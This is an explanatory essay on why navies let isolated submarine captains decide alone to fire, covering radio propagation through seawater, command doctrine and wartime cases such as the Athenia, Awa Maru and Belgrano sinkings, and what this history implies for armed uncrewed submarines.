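# What the authority of isolated submarine captains implies for uncrewed submarines

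## What do submerged captains know, and whom can they ask?

A submarine captain is often out of contact with all superiors. Submarines survive by hiding, and the water that hides them also blocks most radio signals. For generations, navies have therefore written a captain's orders before the boat sails and left the captain to apply them, including the decision to fire. Navies are now building large uncrewed submarines that can travel and act for days or longer without contact. If such a vehicle carries weapons, someone has to decide what it may do with them while nobody can reach it. Both supporters and opponents of letting it fire on its own cite the history of submarine captains.

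A captain may have only weeks-old orders when sonar picks up a ship that may be the enemy's, or a vessel that may be hunting the submarine. The captain knows what the boat's sensors show, what headquarters had passed on by the last broadcast, and what training and experience suggest. The other officers can advise, but to consult anyone ashore the captain must come up near the surface, raise an antenna and transmit, which takes time and may lose the target or reveal the submarine's position.

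Outsiders rarely learn how such a decision was made. On 4 March 2026, in the first week of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, the American submarine *Charlotte* torpedoed and sank the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 40 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. Three weeks later, Parker (2026) observed in *A Torpedo in the Trade Lanes* that Washington had not publicly described the sequence of events. Her account leaves open whether someone ashore ordered the attack on that ship or the captain chose the target under existing orders.

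### Radio through seawater

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives electric currents, the currents turn the wave's energy into heat, and the wave dies away. Engineers measure how fast by the skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of what it was. The Space Academy, an Australian educational site, gives a working formula:

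δ ≈ 500 / √(σf)

Here δ is the skin depth in metres, σ the conductivity of the water in siemens per metre and f the frequency in hertz. For seawater σ is typically 4, the value in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey of underwater networks. Navies broadcast to submarines at very low frequency (VLF), around 20 kilohertz, where the skin depth is about 1.8 metres. At 76 hertz, in the extremely low frequency (ELF) band, the skin depth is about 29 metres.

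Each further skin depth leaves 37 per cent of the remaining signal strength. Ten metres down, a 20-kilohertz signal has about a third of one per cent of its surface strength, while a 76-hertz signal still has 70 per cent. At a hundred metres, the 76-hertz signal is down to 3 per cent and the 20-kilohertz signal is effectively gone. Military satellite signals are useless under water, because at 300 megahertz the formula gives a skin depth of about a centimetre and a half.

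The Space Academy estimates that a submarine with a sensitive receiver can receive VLF signals down to perhaps 20 metres. A deeper boat can receive them through a long trailing wire that floats up towards the surface, but the boat must move slowly. ELF signals reach several hundred feet down, according to the U.S. Navy's *Submarine Communications Shore Infrastructure*, part of a 1995 submarine communications plan.

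Low frequencies carry very little information. The American VLF broadcast of 1995 ran at 50 bits per second on each channel, in a sequence of messages that normally lasted two hours. ELF was far slower. Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications* describes the decisive trial in December 1972, when the submarine *Tinosa*, submerged in the North Atlantic, received a message of twenty characters from a transmitter in Wisconsin. The data rate was 0.03 bits per second, or about 33 seconds per bit. The US Navy therefore used ELF to send a short code signalling the crew to come shallower and collect a longer message by other means.

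A submerged boat cannot reply on the low-frequency bands it receives from shore. A transmitting antenna should ideally be about as long as the wave, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies*, and the wave is 15 kilometres long at 20 kilohertz and nearly 4,000 kilometres long at 76 hertz. A shore station can transmit at these frequencies because it has miles of cable and a power station, and the boat can receive the signal because receiving antennas can be much smaller. To reply, the boat must put a mast above the surface or release a buoy. American attack submarines of the 1990s carried expendable buoys that worked through a satellite, according to the U.S. Navy's *Shipboard Communications Equipment*.

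Sound is the only wireless alternative beyond about 100 metres. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives low-frequency acoustic modems a range of tens or even hundreds of kilometres and a data rate of tens to hundreds of bits per second. That is enough for a friendly ship in the same waters to send a short order, but not for a conversation with a headquarters across an ocean. An enemy with a hydrophone may also hear the order.

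The United States shut down its ELF transmitters in 2004, partly because of their power demands and possible effects on people and the environment. Russia reportedly still runs one near Murmansk. Earlier in 2004, the Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program* reported that without the system, missile submarines would have to run much slower and shallower. A captain who wants to run fast and deep therefore gives up some contact.

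### Three kinds of silence

People call a submarine "out of contact" in three quite different situations.

Submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles (SSBNs) normally keep communications silence, meaning that they do not transmit but may still receive. They do this because a transmission can show an enemy where to look. In *United Kingdom* (2019), an account of how Britain commands its nuclear weapons, the retired British rear admiral John Gower wrote that a missile submarine would break silence only if it could no longer be relied on for its main task. British missile submarines once stood at high readiness to launch and had to be able to receive all the time. They are now at several days' notice to fire, and crews practise continuous reception for part of each patrol.

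People ashore also learn from this kind of silence. In *Command and Control of Submarines and the Supporting Communications*, an early-1990s article in the journal of the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, a general asks how the controllers know that a submarine is on station. They know because it has not reported otherwise. This inference is only as reliable as the submarine's ability to report, because a submarine that has sunk without warning is also silent.

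A missile submarine on patrol can trail an antenna wire at low speed, but doing so hampers an attack submarine, which has to chase and manoeuvre as it hunts ships and other submarines. The attack submarine therefore more often goes deep, where it hears nothing from shore, and comes up to periscope depth now and then to collect and send messages. The Naval Submarine League's *The Silent Service Is on the Air*, written around 1999, describes how these visits became shorter. Captains once waited at periscope depth for hours to copy the 50-baud broadcast, until a satellite system introduced in the mid-1970s cut that to minutes. In a 1999 exercise off California, submarines using chat rooms on a military network did in 15 to 20 minutes what typically took an hour or more.

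Physics imposes some of this isolation, but navies seem to choose the rest. The US Navy's 1995 plan treated a raised mast as a real risk to stealth. The article on command and control argued that submariners had overstated the danger, and that even American forces, which it described as the world's best at hunting submarines, seldom detected masts and antennas. Practice has since moved at least partly in that direction. Gower notes that submarines without nuclear weapons now transmit more on operations because they work more closely with other forces. An attack captain who decides alone today may well be doing so because asking would be slow or risky, which is a weaker reason than being unable to ask.

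In the remaining case, loss of contact, the boat receives nothing, even at listening times, and nothing it sends gets through. The cause may be a broken antenna or a destroyed transmitter. No navy treats this as normal for a crewed submarine, and navies spend heavily to prevent it. The 1995 American plan provided for sixteen aircraft able to broadcast to submarines during and after a nuclear attack. A captain cannot immediately distinguish loss of contact from a night of poor reception, because both begin with a message that does not come. Telling them apart takes time and usually means coming shallower and trying other frequencies.

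An uncrewed submarine, like an attack submarine, would probably go long stretches between listening times as a normal condition. This is an inference from the physics, since it operates in the same seawater and has the same choice between staying deep and exposing an antenna. During those stretches, an attack submarine has a captain and crew who can notice something odd about a target, while the uncrewed vehicle has only what its designers and operators put aboard before it dived.

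### Who may decide

Arguments about captains and machines go wrong quickly when "control" stands for several things at once, so a few terms need fixing.

*Authority* is permission to use a weapon, and *capability* is the physical means to use it without anyone else's help. The crew of a British missile submarine has the capability but ordinarily not the authority. Only the prime minister may order a launch, but according to Gower, the submarine sails with all the information a launch requires. Its missiles also have no *permissive action links*, which are locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code held elsewhere.

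*Delegation* means giving a subordinate, in advance, the authority to decide. An admiral delegates by telling a captain, before the submarine sails, to attack any enemy warships the captain judges worth attacking. Under *positive control*, by contrast, nobody may use a weapon until a genuine order to use it arrives. Missile submarines ordinarily work this way, with the crew waiting for a *firing message*, the authenticated order to launch. Britain adds a *letter of last resort*, a prime minister's sealed instruction to the captain for use if an attack has destroyed the government.

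The *always/never problem* underlies these arrangements. Nuclear weapons must always work when properly ordered and must never be used otherwise, and a measure that serves one demand can weaken the other. Permissive action links on a British boat would stop a rogue crew from launching, but they would also stop a loyal crew if everyone who held the code had died. Gower says Britain does without them because of the last-resort policy.

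Captains have more discretion over conventional weapons. *Rules of engagement* are orders that say when, where and against whom a unit may use force. They might permit a captain to torpedo enemy warships on the high seas but forbid any attack in neutral waters. *Mission command* means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. A captain ordered to keep an enemy fleet from passing a strait, so that a convoy can cross behind it, chooses where to wait and when to attack. Knowing the purpose, the captain can also see that the task has lapsed if the convoy turns back.

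According to the article on command and control, so few messages suffice for this because captain and superior share a large stock of knowledge, cultural as well as factual, and only news has to be sent. The author compares the arrangement to farmers who listen to weather and price reports on the radio and make hundreds of separate decisions without acknowledging the reports. He thought it worked best when the superior was also a submariner.

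Under *command by negation*, a subordinate acts on his or her own plan unless a superior forbids it. A captain at periscope depth might report an intention to attack at dawn and go ahead if no veto comes. Once the boat dives too deep to receive the broadcast, a veto can't reach it, and command by negation becomes delegation even though nobody decided to delegate. Under positive control, the boat does nothing if it receives no order. Both methods need only a link from shore to boat at the critical moment, and some signals can still get through seawater in that direction.

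The usual terms for machines come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An example would be an uncrewed submarine that waits off a port and torpedoes any vessel whose sound matches a certain class of frigate. A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, as when a crew picks out one ship and fires a homing torpedo so that its seeker should find only that ship. Under the directive, a particular flotilla counts as a selected group but a type of ship does not, so an operator who programs "frigates of this class" into a vehicle before it leaves harbour has not selected a target.

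The directive also recognises supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A vehicle running deep and far from friendly forces could hardly qualify, because no order to stop would reach it in time.

Loss of communications is also a standard argument for autonomous weapons in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives their expected benefit as the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied. Submarine captains have always worked in such conditions, and their navies let them fire. But isolation explains only why the decision had to be made aboard, not why navies were willing to let a captain make it. They may have had reasons, such as the captain's judgement or liability to court martial, that do not apply to an uncrewed vehicle. This leaves open whether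 the captains' authority is a precedent for giving authority to machines that cannot be reached.

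## How did navies come to let captains decide alone?

Captains decided alone long before there were submarines. A frigate captain bound for the East Indies around 1800 sailed with written orders from the Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy, and might wait most of a year for the answer to a letter. Until then he had to judge whether a strange ship was an enemy, and sometimes whether the war was still on. On 30 June 1815, in the Sunda Strait, the American sloop *Peacock* met the *Nautilus*, a small warship of the British East India Company, whose commander announced that Britain and the United States had made peace. The peace was by then four months old, but Captain Lewis Warrington of the *Peacock* suspected a trick and opened fire, killing several men. A government could do little to prevent such mistakes except keep its warships near home.

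### Cable and wireless

By the early 1870s undersea telegraph cables connected London with India, Singapore and Hong Kong, and orders that had taken months to arrive now took hours or days. Rear Admiral Caspar Goodrich, who had served in the US Asiatic Squadron, recalled that an officer out there was really somebody before the cable, and afterwards was "a damned errand boy at the end of a telegraph wire". In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, the US naval officer Tim McGeehan quotes the remark as an early example of a pattern he sees continuing to the present, in which senior officers use each new means of communication to take decisions back from their juniors.

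Telegraph cables ended at the harbour, so a captain at sea was as free as ever until he reached the next port. Wireless could also reach him at sea. McGeehan found two newspaper articles from 1908 about its arrival in the Royal Navy. In one, the journalist W. T. Stead looked forward to the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, directing fleets from London "as if they were maneuvering beneath his office windows". The other reported that officers afloat feared this, which they called "armchair control". One officer welcomed the new wireless station as a source of news but expected the Admiralty to use it in wartime to interfere with fleet commanders. Nobody in either article doubted that wireless made close control possible, but they disagreed about whether the navy should want it.

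In January 1941, Admiral Ernest King, who commanded American naval forces in the Atlantic, complained in an order that senior officers in his own service were telling subordinates how to do things as well as what to do. The order is the first of two that make up *Admiral E.J. King's Philosophy of Command*. King wanted orders to state what to do, and possibly when and where, but to let subordinates decide how, an approach now called mission command.

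King listed several causes of close supervision. Seniors were anxious that nothing in their commands should attract criticism, and their staffs did work that belonged to lower levels. Juniors feared that a mistake would cost them promotion, and both sides had grown used to what he called "nursing". He did not list radio as a cause. He argued that war would leave no time for nursing, and that officers who had never practised deciding for themselves would be unable to start. As evidence that they could cope, he pointed first to submerged submarines, whose officers constantly had to judge and act without advice, and then to aircraft and to surface ships in thick weather. He was using the submarine captain to argue for trusting officers whom a superior could easily reach.

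Three months later King had to issue a correction. He wrote that initiative did not entitle anyone to disregard instructions or "depart unnecessarily" from them, and that an officer should use initiative only after applying all his education, training, experience and skill to the problem.

### Two submarine campaigns

German and American submarines of the Second World War had broadly similar means of communication, but their admirals used them very differently. Both navies' boats spent most of their time on the surface, dived mainly to attack or escape, and could exchange messages by high-frequency radio with a headquarters thousands of miles away.

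Karl Dönitz directed the German U-boats in the Atlantic from headquarters in occupied France and later from Berlin. He strung boats out in a line across the likely path of a convoy. The first captain to sight the convoy reported its position, then followed at a distance and sent updates. Meanwhile, headquarters ordered the other boats to close in for a joint attack, usually at night. Captains also radioed their fuel state, the weather and the ships they had sunk.

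This let Dönitz gather many boats in the right place. In March 1943 about forty boats converged on two convoys, HX 229 and SC 122, and sank 22 merchant ships for the loss of one U-boat. No captain could have arranged that by himself, because he could see only a few miles from his conning tower.

But every report was also a radio signal that the Allies could hear. Shore stations, and from 1942 many escort ships, took bearings on these signals, so an escort could follow a bearing towards the shadowing boat and force it to dive. British codebreakers read much of the traffic from mid-1941, lost the ability to do so in February 1942 when the Germans introduced a more complex cipher machine, and regained it that December. The Admiralty used what they learned to steer convoys around the waiting lines of U-boats. In May 1943 Germany lost 41 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew his boats from the main North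 Atlantic convoy routes. Radar, long-range aircraft and more escorts also contributed greatly to that defeat, so radio discipline alone would probably not have prevented it.

Even Dönitz left the attack itself to his captains. Headquarters decided where the boats went and when a pack should attack. Once in contact, each captain chose his target, made his approach and fired, within standing rules about which ships he might sink.

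American submarine captains in the Pacific worked for admirals at Pearl Harbor and in Australia, who gave each captain a patrol area and mostly left him to hunt in it as he saw fit. Captains listened to nightly broadcasts from headquarters but transmitted sparingly. Because American codebreakers were reading many of Japan's convoy messages, a captain might learn from a broadcast where a convoy would be at noon the next day. He then worked out whether he could reach it and how to attack. His superiors exercised much of their control over him after the patrol, when he handed in a report and they attached written comments.

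The boats were harder to find as a result, and a captain could act at once on what he saw. But poor captains were hard to spot. Peacetime exercises had rewarded caution, and a captain could spend weeks in his area and come home with nothing before anyone ashore could ask whether he had been unlucky or timid. During 1942 the US Navy removed roughly three in ten of its submarine captains, many for lack of results. Lone boats also struggled to do much damage to a defended convoy. From late 1943 the navy sent out small packs, typically of three boats, with the pack's commander aboard one of them, so the boats could coordinate over short-range radio without going through Pearl Harbor.

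American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost. The United States lost 52 submarines in the war, while Germany lost more than 700 U-boats. These totals don't show which method of command was better, because Japan was slow to organise convoys and its escorts were far weaker than the Allies'. The two campaigns do show that admirals partly chose how much freedom their captains had, since the equipment allowed either method.

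### Losing autonomy and asking for it back

During the Cold War, American submarines kept quiet to avoid detection by the Soviet navy. James Patton, who commanded the attack submarine *Pargo* in the 1970s, went to sea with orders that answered most of his questions, and he typically received a couple of messages a day. He told the Associated Press that captains and their superiors ashore shared a culture like a marriage, in which one partner can be a thousand miles away and still know what the other would object to (*Admiral calls to bolster sub commanders' autonomy*, The Day).

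Control tightened once the Soviet threat had gone and nobody was interfering with American communications. Vice Admiral Michael Connor, while commanding the US submarine force, described 10 or 15 years in which all the services had carried out small, precise operations under precise control from above. Three submarine admirals had already admitted the drawbacks in *Design for Undersea Warfare* (2011). They wrote that headquarters tended to limit captains' freedom, and that sharing responsibility between the ship and its superiors was making it harder for captains to succeed. They wanted to "return tactical initiative to the operating forces".

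In 2013, Connor feared that a cyberattack or jamming could cut submarines off from headquarters, and he wanted captains who could keep fighting with little guidance. Holmes (2013), a naval commentator who had served briefly under Connor in the submarine *Pittsburgh*, thought giving captains this authority looked like a matter of expediency, since nobody else would be there to take charge.

American submarines in the Second World War could have communicated on the surface at night about as freely as U-boats did. Connor's remark that they did not communicate much "because we couldn't" is therefore only partly right, since it holds for boats running submerged by day.

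His successors made the case for autonomy in a series of documents called *Commander's Intent*, a military term for a statement of what an operation is for and how it should end. The U.S. Submarine Force's *Commander's Intent 3.0* (2020) calls commanding officers "the center of gravity for the Undersea Force". It tells captains to use their full authority and adds, "You're in command—so, command." It also warns squadron commanders that holding captains accountable without undercutting them will be among the hardest parts of the job.

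The same admirals also want closer coordination. They credit the force with both "unparalleled autonomy of the unit commander" and a "tight" structure of command and control. Submarines often operated autonomously in the Second World War, they write, but in a future war they expect them to work closely with aircraft, special forces and space and cyber units. A submarine can be both autonomous and coordinated if others set the time and place and its captain chooses the method, but such coordination needs communications, which Connor expected to lose. In February 2026 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, favored autonomy. He told a San Diego audience that in a conflict submarines "will not be waiting for permission or reach-back about what ...", according to Navy Dispatch's *CNO remarks to Navy Submarine League Pacific Southwest* (2026).

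Uncrewed vehicles come under the same admirals but have a different role. The 2020 edition defines the undersea forces these admirals lead as "the submarines, unmanned undersea vehicles, and fixed and mobile undersea systems". It also lists the vehicles with seabed sensors and power connections as equipment for seabed warfare. Its two pages of guidance on using authority are for commanding officers. Admirals have more recently described uncrewed systems as support for crewed ones. In Naval News' *US Navy Seeks 'Seabed Superiority' in Undersea Warfare Push*, Vice Admiral Seif spoke of systems that "extend the reach of our crewed platforms", and an admiral named Cavanaugh at the Pacific Submarine Force said in 2026 that uncrewed vehicles were meant to "augment our manned submarines".

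### What captains gave in return

Navies examine officers over many years before giving them command of a submarine. The best-known examination is the Royal Navy's Submarine Command Course, which began in 1917 and is known as Perisher. The nickname comes either from "periscope" or from the number of students who fail, or "perish". *The Franchise of the Deep*, a chapter of *The Silent Deep* (2015) by the historians Peter Hennessy and James Jinks, describes the course from the inside. Students usually take it in their late twenties or early thirties, after ten to fifteen years of experience, and those who pass generally wait until their late thirties or early forties to command a submarine. The navy also requires the course for every second-in-command of a nuclear submarine.

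The course lasts about five months and takes four to six students at a time. An experienced former captain, known as Teacher, runs it. He tests the students in classrooms and simulators for most of that time, and only those who are good enough go to sea. There they take turns as captain of a real submarine while frigates, aircraft and sometimes another submarine hunt it. According to the Royal Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders put to the test aboard HMS Artful* (2021), the students in *Artful* had to keep the boat safe with only the periscope and a stopwatch while warships charged at them, and to judge when to go deep. The exercises ran around the clock, partly to find out whether students could manage their sleep and still think.

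Teacher assesses students' judgement about risk as well as their skill. Commodore Steve Garrett, a former captain, told Hennessy that some students get the risk "blatantly wrong to achieve the mission". His colleague Captain Paul Halton said examiners also have to ask whether a student who calls something too dangerous is just being timid. A student who fails may never serve in a submarine again. Garrett said failure is irrecoverable because the whole test takes place in front of the crew.

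Published failure rates differ. In a 2020 article on the frigate *Sutherland*, the Royal Navy said that typically fewer than half pass, while Sky History gives a failure rate of 25 per cent over the life of the course. Halton said in 2012 that the service needed eight officers a year to take it and, if possible, six to pass, which is also a 25 per cent failure rate. Three of the five students aboard *Artful* in 2021 passed. Classes are so small that one student can change the rate considerably, and the sources may differ in whether they count students whom Teacher stops before the sea phase. Halton's target also shows that a navy's need for captains limits how strict it can be. In *Sustaining the Submarine Force Competitive Edge*, published in Proceedings, an American submarine admiral raised a related worry that too many junior officers were leaving, which shrank the pool from which the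 navy could choose.

Captains also accept standing orders, permanent instructions that narrow their choices on every patrol. Garrett said Perisher teaches students to operate within rules on speed, depth and what to do when a frigate is close. Teacher lets them go outside those rules only in the last phase, once they have shown that they know the boundaries.

Finally, captains accept liability. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and delegating a task does not remove it. New captains have had to sign a letter acknowledging their responsibilities. The U.S. Navy's *Charge of Command* (2024), the version Admiral Lisa Franchetti issued that October, tells them that they assume "absolute ownership" from the first day and refers them to laws that "both empower and bind" them. The navy enforces this responsibility in peacetime too. After the attack submarine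 *Connecticut* struck an undersea mountain in October 2021, the fleet commander removed both the captain and the second-in-command, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Connecticut (SSN 22) command leadership relieved* (2021).

### Isolation and trust

A supporter of armed uncrewed submarines might say that all this training is secondary, and that captains decide alone because nobody can reach them. Much of the history supports this view. Superiors tightened control when the telegraph arrived, and again after the Cold War, when American communications went unchallenged. Connor asked for autonomy because he expected to lose contact.

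Isolation can't be the whole explanation, though. American captains in the Pacific had more freedom than U-boat captains with comparable radios, and King demanded initiative even from officers whose superiors could easily reach them. He thought a trained officer on the spot would often decide faster and well enough.

Perhaps navies examine captains so carefully because they have to leave them alone. Selection would then be a consequence of isolation, not a separate reason for the captains' authority. The age of sail gives this some support. The Royal Navy of 1800 examined its lieutenants, but patronage strongly influenced who became a captain, and those captains had more freedom than any since. Careful selection also doesn't guarantee good captains, as the removals of 1942 showed. Still, the US Navy responded to those failures by replacing the captains, not by directing attacks from Pearl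 Harbor, although its radios would have let it try.

Missile submarines are the strongest evidence that isolation alone does not lead navies to let captains decide everything. Garrett compared their captains' independence to that of an eighteenth-century frigate "going round the world", because they cannot even tell headquarters what has broken. These captains have passed Perisher, the command course required of every British submarine captain, and they run the boat as they judge best for months. Yet they ordinarily may not fire a missile until an order arrives.

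## What happened when captains decided alone in conventional war?

Captains armed only with conventional torpedoes have rarely had to wait for such an order. Navies gave them permission in advance to attack some ships and not others, and left them to identify the ships they found. One captain in September 1939 and another in April 1945 misidentified their targets, and each sank a ship that his government had told him to spare. In May 1982, a captain knew which ship he was following but had to wait more than a day for permission to sink it.

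### U-30 and the *Athenia*

The German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* off north-west Ireland on the evening of 3 September 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war. The liner had left Liverpool for Canada the day before with about 1,400 passengers and crew. The American embassy in London counted 314 Americans among them, according to a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Mine Blamed By Germans*.

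Much of what we know about the captain's side comes from the trial of the leading Nazis, recorded in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). Dönitz swore that he had given his U-boat captains very strict orders to treat merchant ships under naval prize law, which required a submarine to stop a merchant ship, search it, and see the people aboard to safety before sinking it. Warships had no such protection, and they included armed merchant cruisers, which were usually liners that a navy had fitted with guns. Dönitz had told his captains to watch for these cruisers in the approaches to Britain. So on the first evening of the war, Oberleutnant Fritz-Julius Lemp, the 26-year-old captain of U-30, had to tell passenger liners from armed merchant cruisers.

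The *Athenia* was zigzagging without lights, as a warship certainly would, though a nervous merchant captain might do the same. Lemp fired without warning. Adolf Schmidt, one of his crew, swore that he heard one torpedo hit and that one or two others failed to explode. Lemp waited for darkness, surfaced, and called Schmidt up to look at the ship, which was listing, with much commotion on board. The *Chronology of World War II* counts 112 dead, including 28 Americans; other counts go as high as 118.

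Lemp did not report the attack to headquarters. According to Sanger, in *Meet the Character Fritz-Julius Lemp, Part 4*, he feared that a transmission would give away his position. Sanger also writes that Lemp's radio operator had picked up a distress call with the ship's name, so Lemp probably knew by then which ship he had hit. Berlin still had no report from U-30 when the news broke the next day. German radio falsely denied that a submarine was responsible, arguing that such an attack would have broken strict orders, and the people who issued the denial may well have believed it.

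That excuse no longer held after 27 September, when U-30 reached Wilhelmshaven and Lemp told Dönitz in private that he had taken the *Athenia* for an armed merchant cruiser on patrol. The naval command ordered total secrecy. It decided against a court martial because it was satisfied that Lemp had acted in good faith. Dönitz questioned him and concluded that he had taken reasonable care, but not enough to establish what the ship was. The navy replaced a page of the boat's log with one that put U-30 some 200 miles west of the sinking. The dates on the new page were in Arabic numerals, while those in the rest of the log were in Roman ones. On 23 October, the Nazi Party newspaper accused Churchill of sinking the *Athenia*.

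There are reasons to doubt that the sinking was a mistake. Dönitz was on trial when the court heard his account, and he misremembered the date of the boat's return by nearly two weeks. Prosecutors also had an order from 22 September 1939 in which he told captains to justify sinking a merchant ship by writing in the log that they might have confused it with a warship. According to Papers Past's *German Naval Warfare*, a 1947 press report on German documents, Lemp knew he had disobeyed and pleaded over-excitement at the outbreak of war. But he could have been both over-excited and mistaken. In other testimony held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, Dönitz's deputy said that in the first hours of the war Lemp would not have checked the ship as conscientiously as he might have otherwise.

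Lemp's later conduct also supports the view that he had made a mistake. On the same patrol he stopped the freighter *Fanad Head*, as the rules required, and sent a party aboard to examine her. British aircraft arrived while his men were still on the freighter, and U-30 barely escaped. Dönitz wrote in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1939) that the episode showed how hard it was for submarines to follow prize law. Other captains did follow it, far from any supervision. In the second half of September, Dönitz recorded that his boats had brought in two Finnish ships and one Estonian ship as prizes instead of sinking them.

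Berlin had hoped to avoid the political damage that followed. Grand Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, believed that the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915 had turned world opinion against Germany, and Lemp's orders forbade attacks on passenger ships, as Sanger explains. Britain concluded that Germany had begun unrestricted submarine warfare, and anti-German feeling rose in the United States. Germany at first tightened its restrictions, but by 24 September it was letting captains sink merchant ships that used their radios when stopped, and further exceptions followed.

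### *Queenfish* and the *Awa Maru*

American captains in the Pacific operated under the opposite rule. They had been under orders since December 1941 to sink Japanese shipping without warning, so if Washington wanted to spare a particular ship, it had to tell every captain who might meet her.

Early in 1945 the United States wanted to spare the *Awa Maru* because it had promised safe passage to Japanese ships that would carry 2,000 tons of relief supplies to Allied prisoners. According to *The Sinking and the Salvage of the Awa Maru*, a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, Japan sent the ship's route and timetable through Switzerland. The ship would carry white crosses on its sides, funnels and hatch covers, light them at night, and run with its navigation lights on. The Japanese also crammed it with war supplies for their own troops, and on the way home it carried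 raw materials and technicians that Japan badly needed.

The US Navy broadcast its first warning three times a night for three nights. The message gave the exact route and schedule, described the ship, and directed all submarines to let her pass. The submarine *Queenfish*, on her way from Hawaii to Saipan, never received a readable copy because of atmospheric conditions. Her communications officer was not much concerned, because the navy had sent the message in plain language and important messages always came in cipher. He could also pick up a copy at Saipan, which he did. While *Queenfish* was there in early March, the navy repeated the message three times a day for another three days. Someone aboard then filed it without showing it to the captain, Commander Charles Loughlin, for reasons nobody fully explained.

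Loughlin did see the last warning, which reached him by 28 March, while he was on patrol in the Taiwan Strait. He was to "let pass the Awa Maru carrying prisoner of war supplies". She would pass through "your areas" between 30 March and 4 April, lit at night and "plastered with white crosses". But the message did not include her route, and it went to every submarine from Australia to the Aleutian Islands, so "your areas" covered much of an ocean. Whoever wrote it apparently assumed that each captain had read the earlier message.

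On the night of 1 April another submarine in Loughlin's pack, *Sea Fox*, reported attacking a small convoy, and he hurried towards it through fog. Shortly before midnight his radar showed a ship at 17,000 yards, the range at which it normally picked up Japanese destroyers. The ship was making 16 knots in a straight line towards the scene of the attack, and Loughlin took it for a warship. He closed to 1,200 yards and did not dare go closer, but visibility was only about 200 yards, so he could not see any crosses or lights. He fired four torpedoes, set to run three feet deep as for a destroyer, and all four hit.

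The *Awa Maru* was carrying 2,004 people. *Queenfish* searched for survivors and picked up one, a steward, who told Loughlin which ship he had sunk.

Loughlin reported the attack promptly. Admiral King, who now commanded the whole US Fleet, ordered *Queenfish* to Guam, where the commander of the Pacific submarines met Loughlin on the dock and removed him from command. At the court martial, Loughlin persuaded the board that his attack was warranted on the information he had. The board found him guilty only of negligence and gave him a letter of admonition. Admiral Nimitz, the commander in the Pacific, feared that Japan would take revenge on its prisoners, and the light sentence enraged him. He gave the members of the board a letter of reprimand, a heavier penalty than Loughlin's.

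The verdict seems about right. Loughlin had known for several days that a protected ship was somewhere in the Pacific, and he could have asked his officers or headquarters where it was due. His ignorance had little to do with being at sea, and a better radio would not have helped. *Queenfish* missed the first nine transmissions because of bad reception, but the crew then received the full text and had it on file for weeks.

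### *Conqueror* and the *General Belgrano*

In 1982 the British government controlled its submarines more tightly. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April, and Britain sent a task force under Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward to take them back. From 30 April British forces could attack any Argentine warship inside a total exclusion zone extending 200 nautical miles from the islands. Outside the zone, the rules of engagement let submarines attack Argentina's aircraft carrier if it posed a threat, but not the cruiser *General Belgrano*.

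The nuclear-powered submarine *Conqueror* had orders to find the cruiser *Belgrano* and stay with her. *Conqueror*'s captain, Commander Chris Wreford-Brown, helped with a history of the episode published by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He sighted the *Belgrano* shortly before 2 p.m. London time on 1 May, refuelling from a tanker and accompanied by two destroyers. (The history labels its times as local, but they match London's only if they are GMT, an hour behind.) He already had orders to attack as soon as the rules allowed, but the ships were skirting the zone about twenty miles outside it, so he followed them.

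By the early morning of 2 May, Woodward thought he faced a pincer attack. The Argentine carrier had slipped past the submarines to the north, and the *Belgrano* was to the south with two destroyers carrying Exocet anti-ship missiles. He believed that if he lost either of his own carriers, Britain would have to abandon the operation. He also feared that the *Belgrano* would cross the Burdwood Bank, where *Conqueror* would have to come close to the surface and might lose track of her.

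*Conqueror* took its orders from Vice Admiral Peter Herbert at Northwood, the fleet headquarters near London, not from Woodward. Woodward still sent it the order "Attack Belgrano group." The signal could reach the submarine only if Northwood put it on the submarine broadcast, and Herbert's staff did not, as Woodward had expected. Woodward had gone well beyond his authority to make London decide quickly.

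It worked. Ministers met at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and widened the rules at about 1 p.m., according to Thatcher's *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*. Submarines could now attack Argentine warships outside the zone, but only within certain geographical limits, as she later told Parliament (Hansard, 1985). Wreford-Brown had not asked for the change, a minister confirmed (Hansard, 1984).

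Northwood sent the new rules at 1.30 p.m., but *Conqueror* was running deep, and her crew began to read the broadcast only after she came up, soon after 3 p.m. Rough seas had damaged her wireless mast off South Georgia in late April, and two nights of repair work on the surface had not fixed it. The first copy was garbled, so the crew requested the message from the satellite repeatedly until they had a clean copy at around 5 p.m. Wreford-Brown said getting the message should have taken a few minutes. He then had to catch up with the ships and work round to the side of the cruiser away from the destroyers. He fired three torpedoes at 7.57 p.m. from 1,400 yards. At least two hit, and 323 people died.

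The captain received a readable copy of the ministers' decision four hours after they made it, and he attacked three hours later. When the readable copy arrived, he had been in contact with the cruiser for about 27 hours. GCHQ gives the figure as 25 hours, which fits the time the garbled copy arrived.

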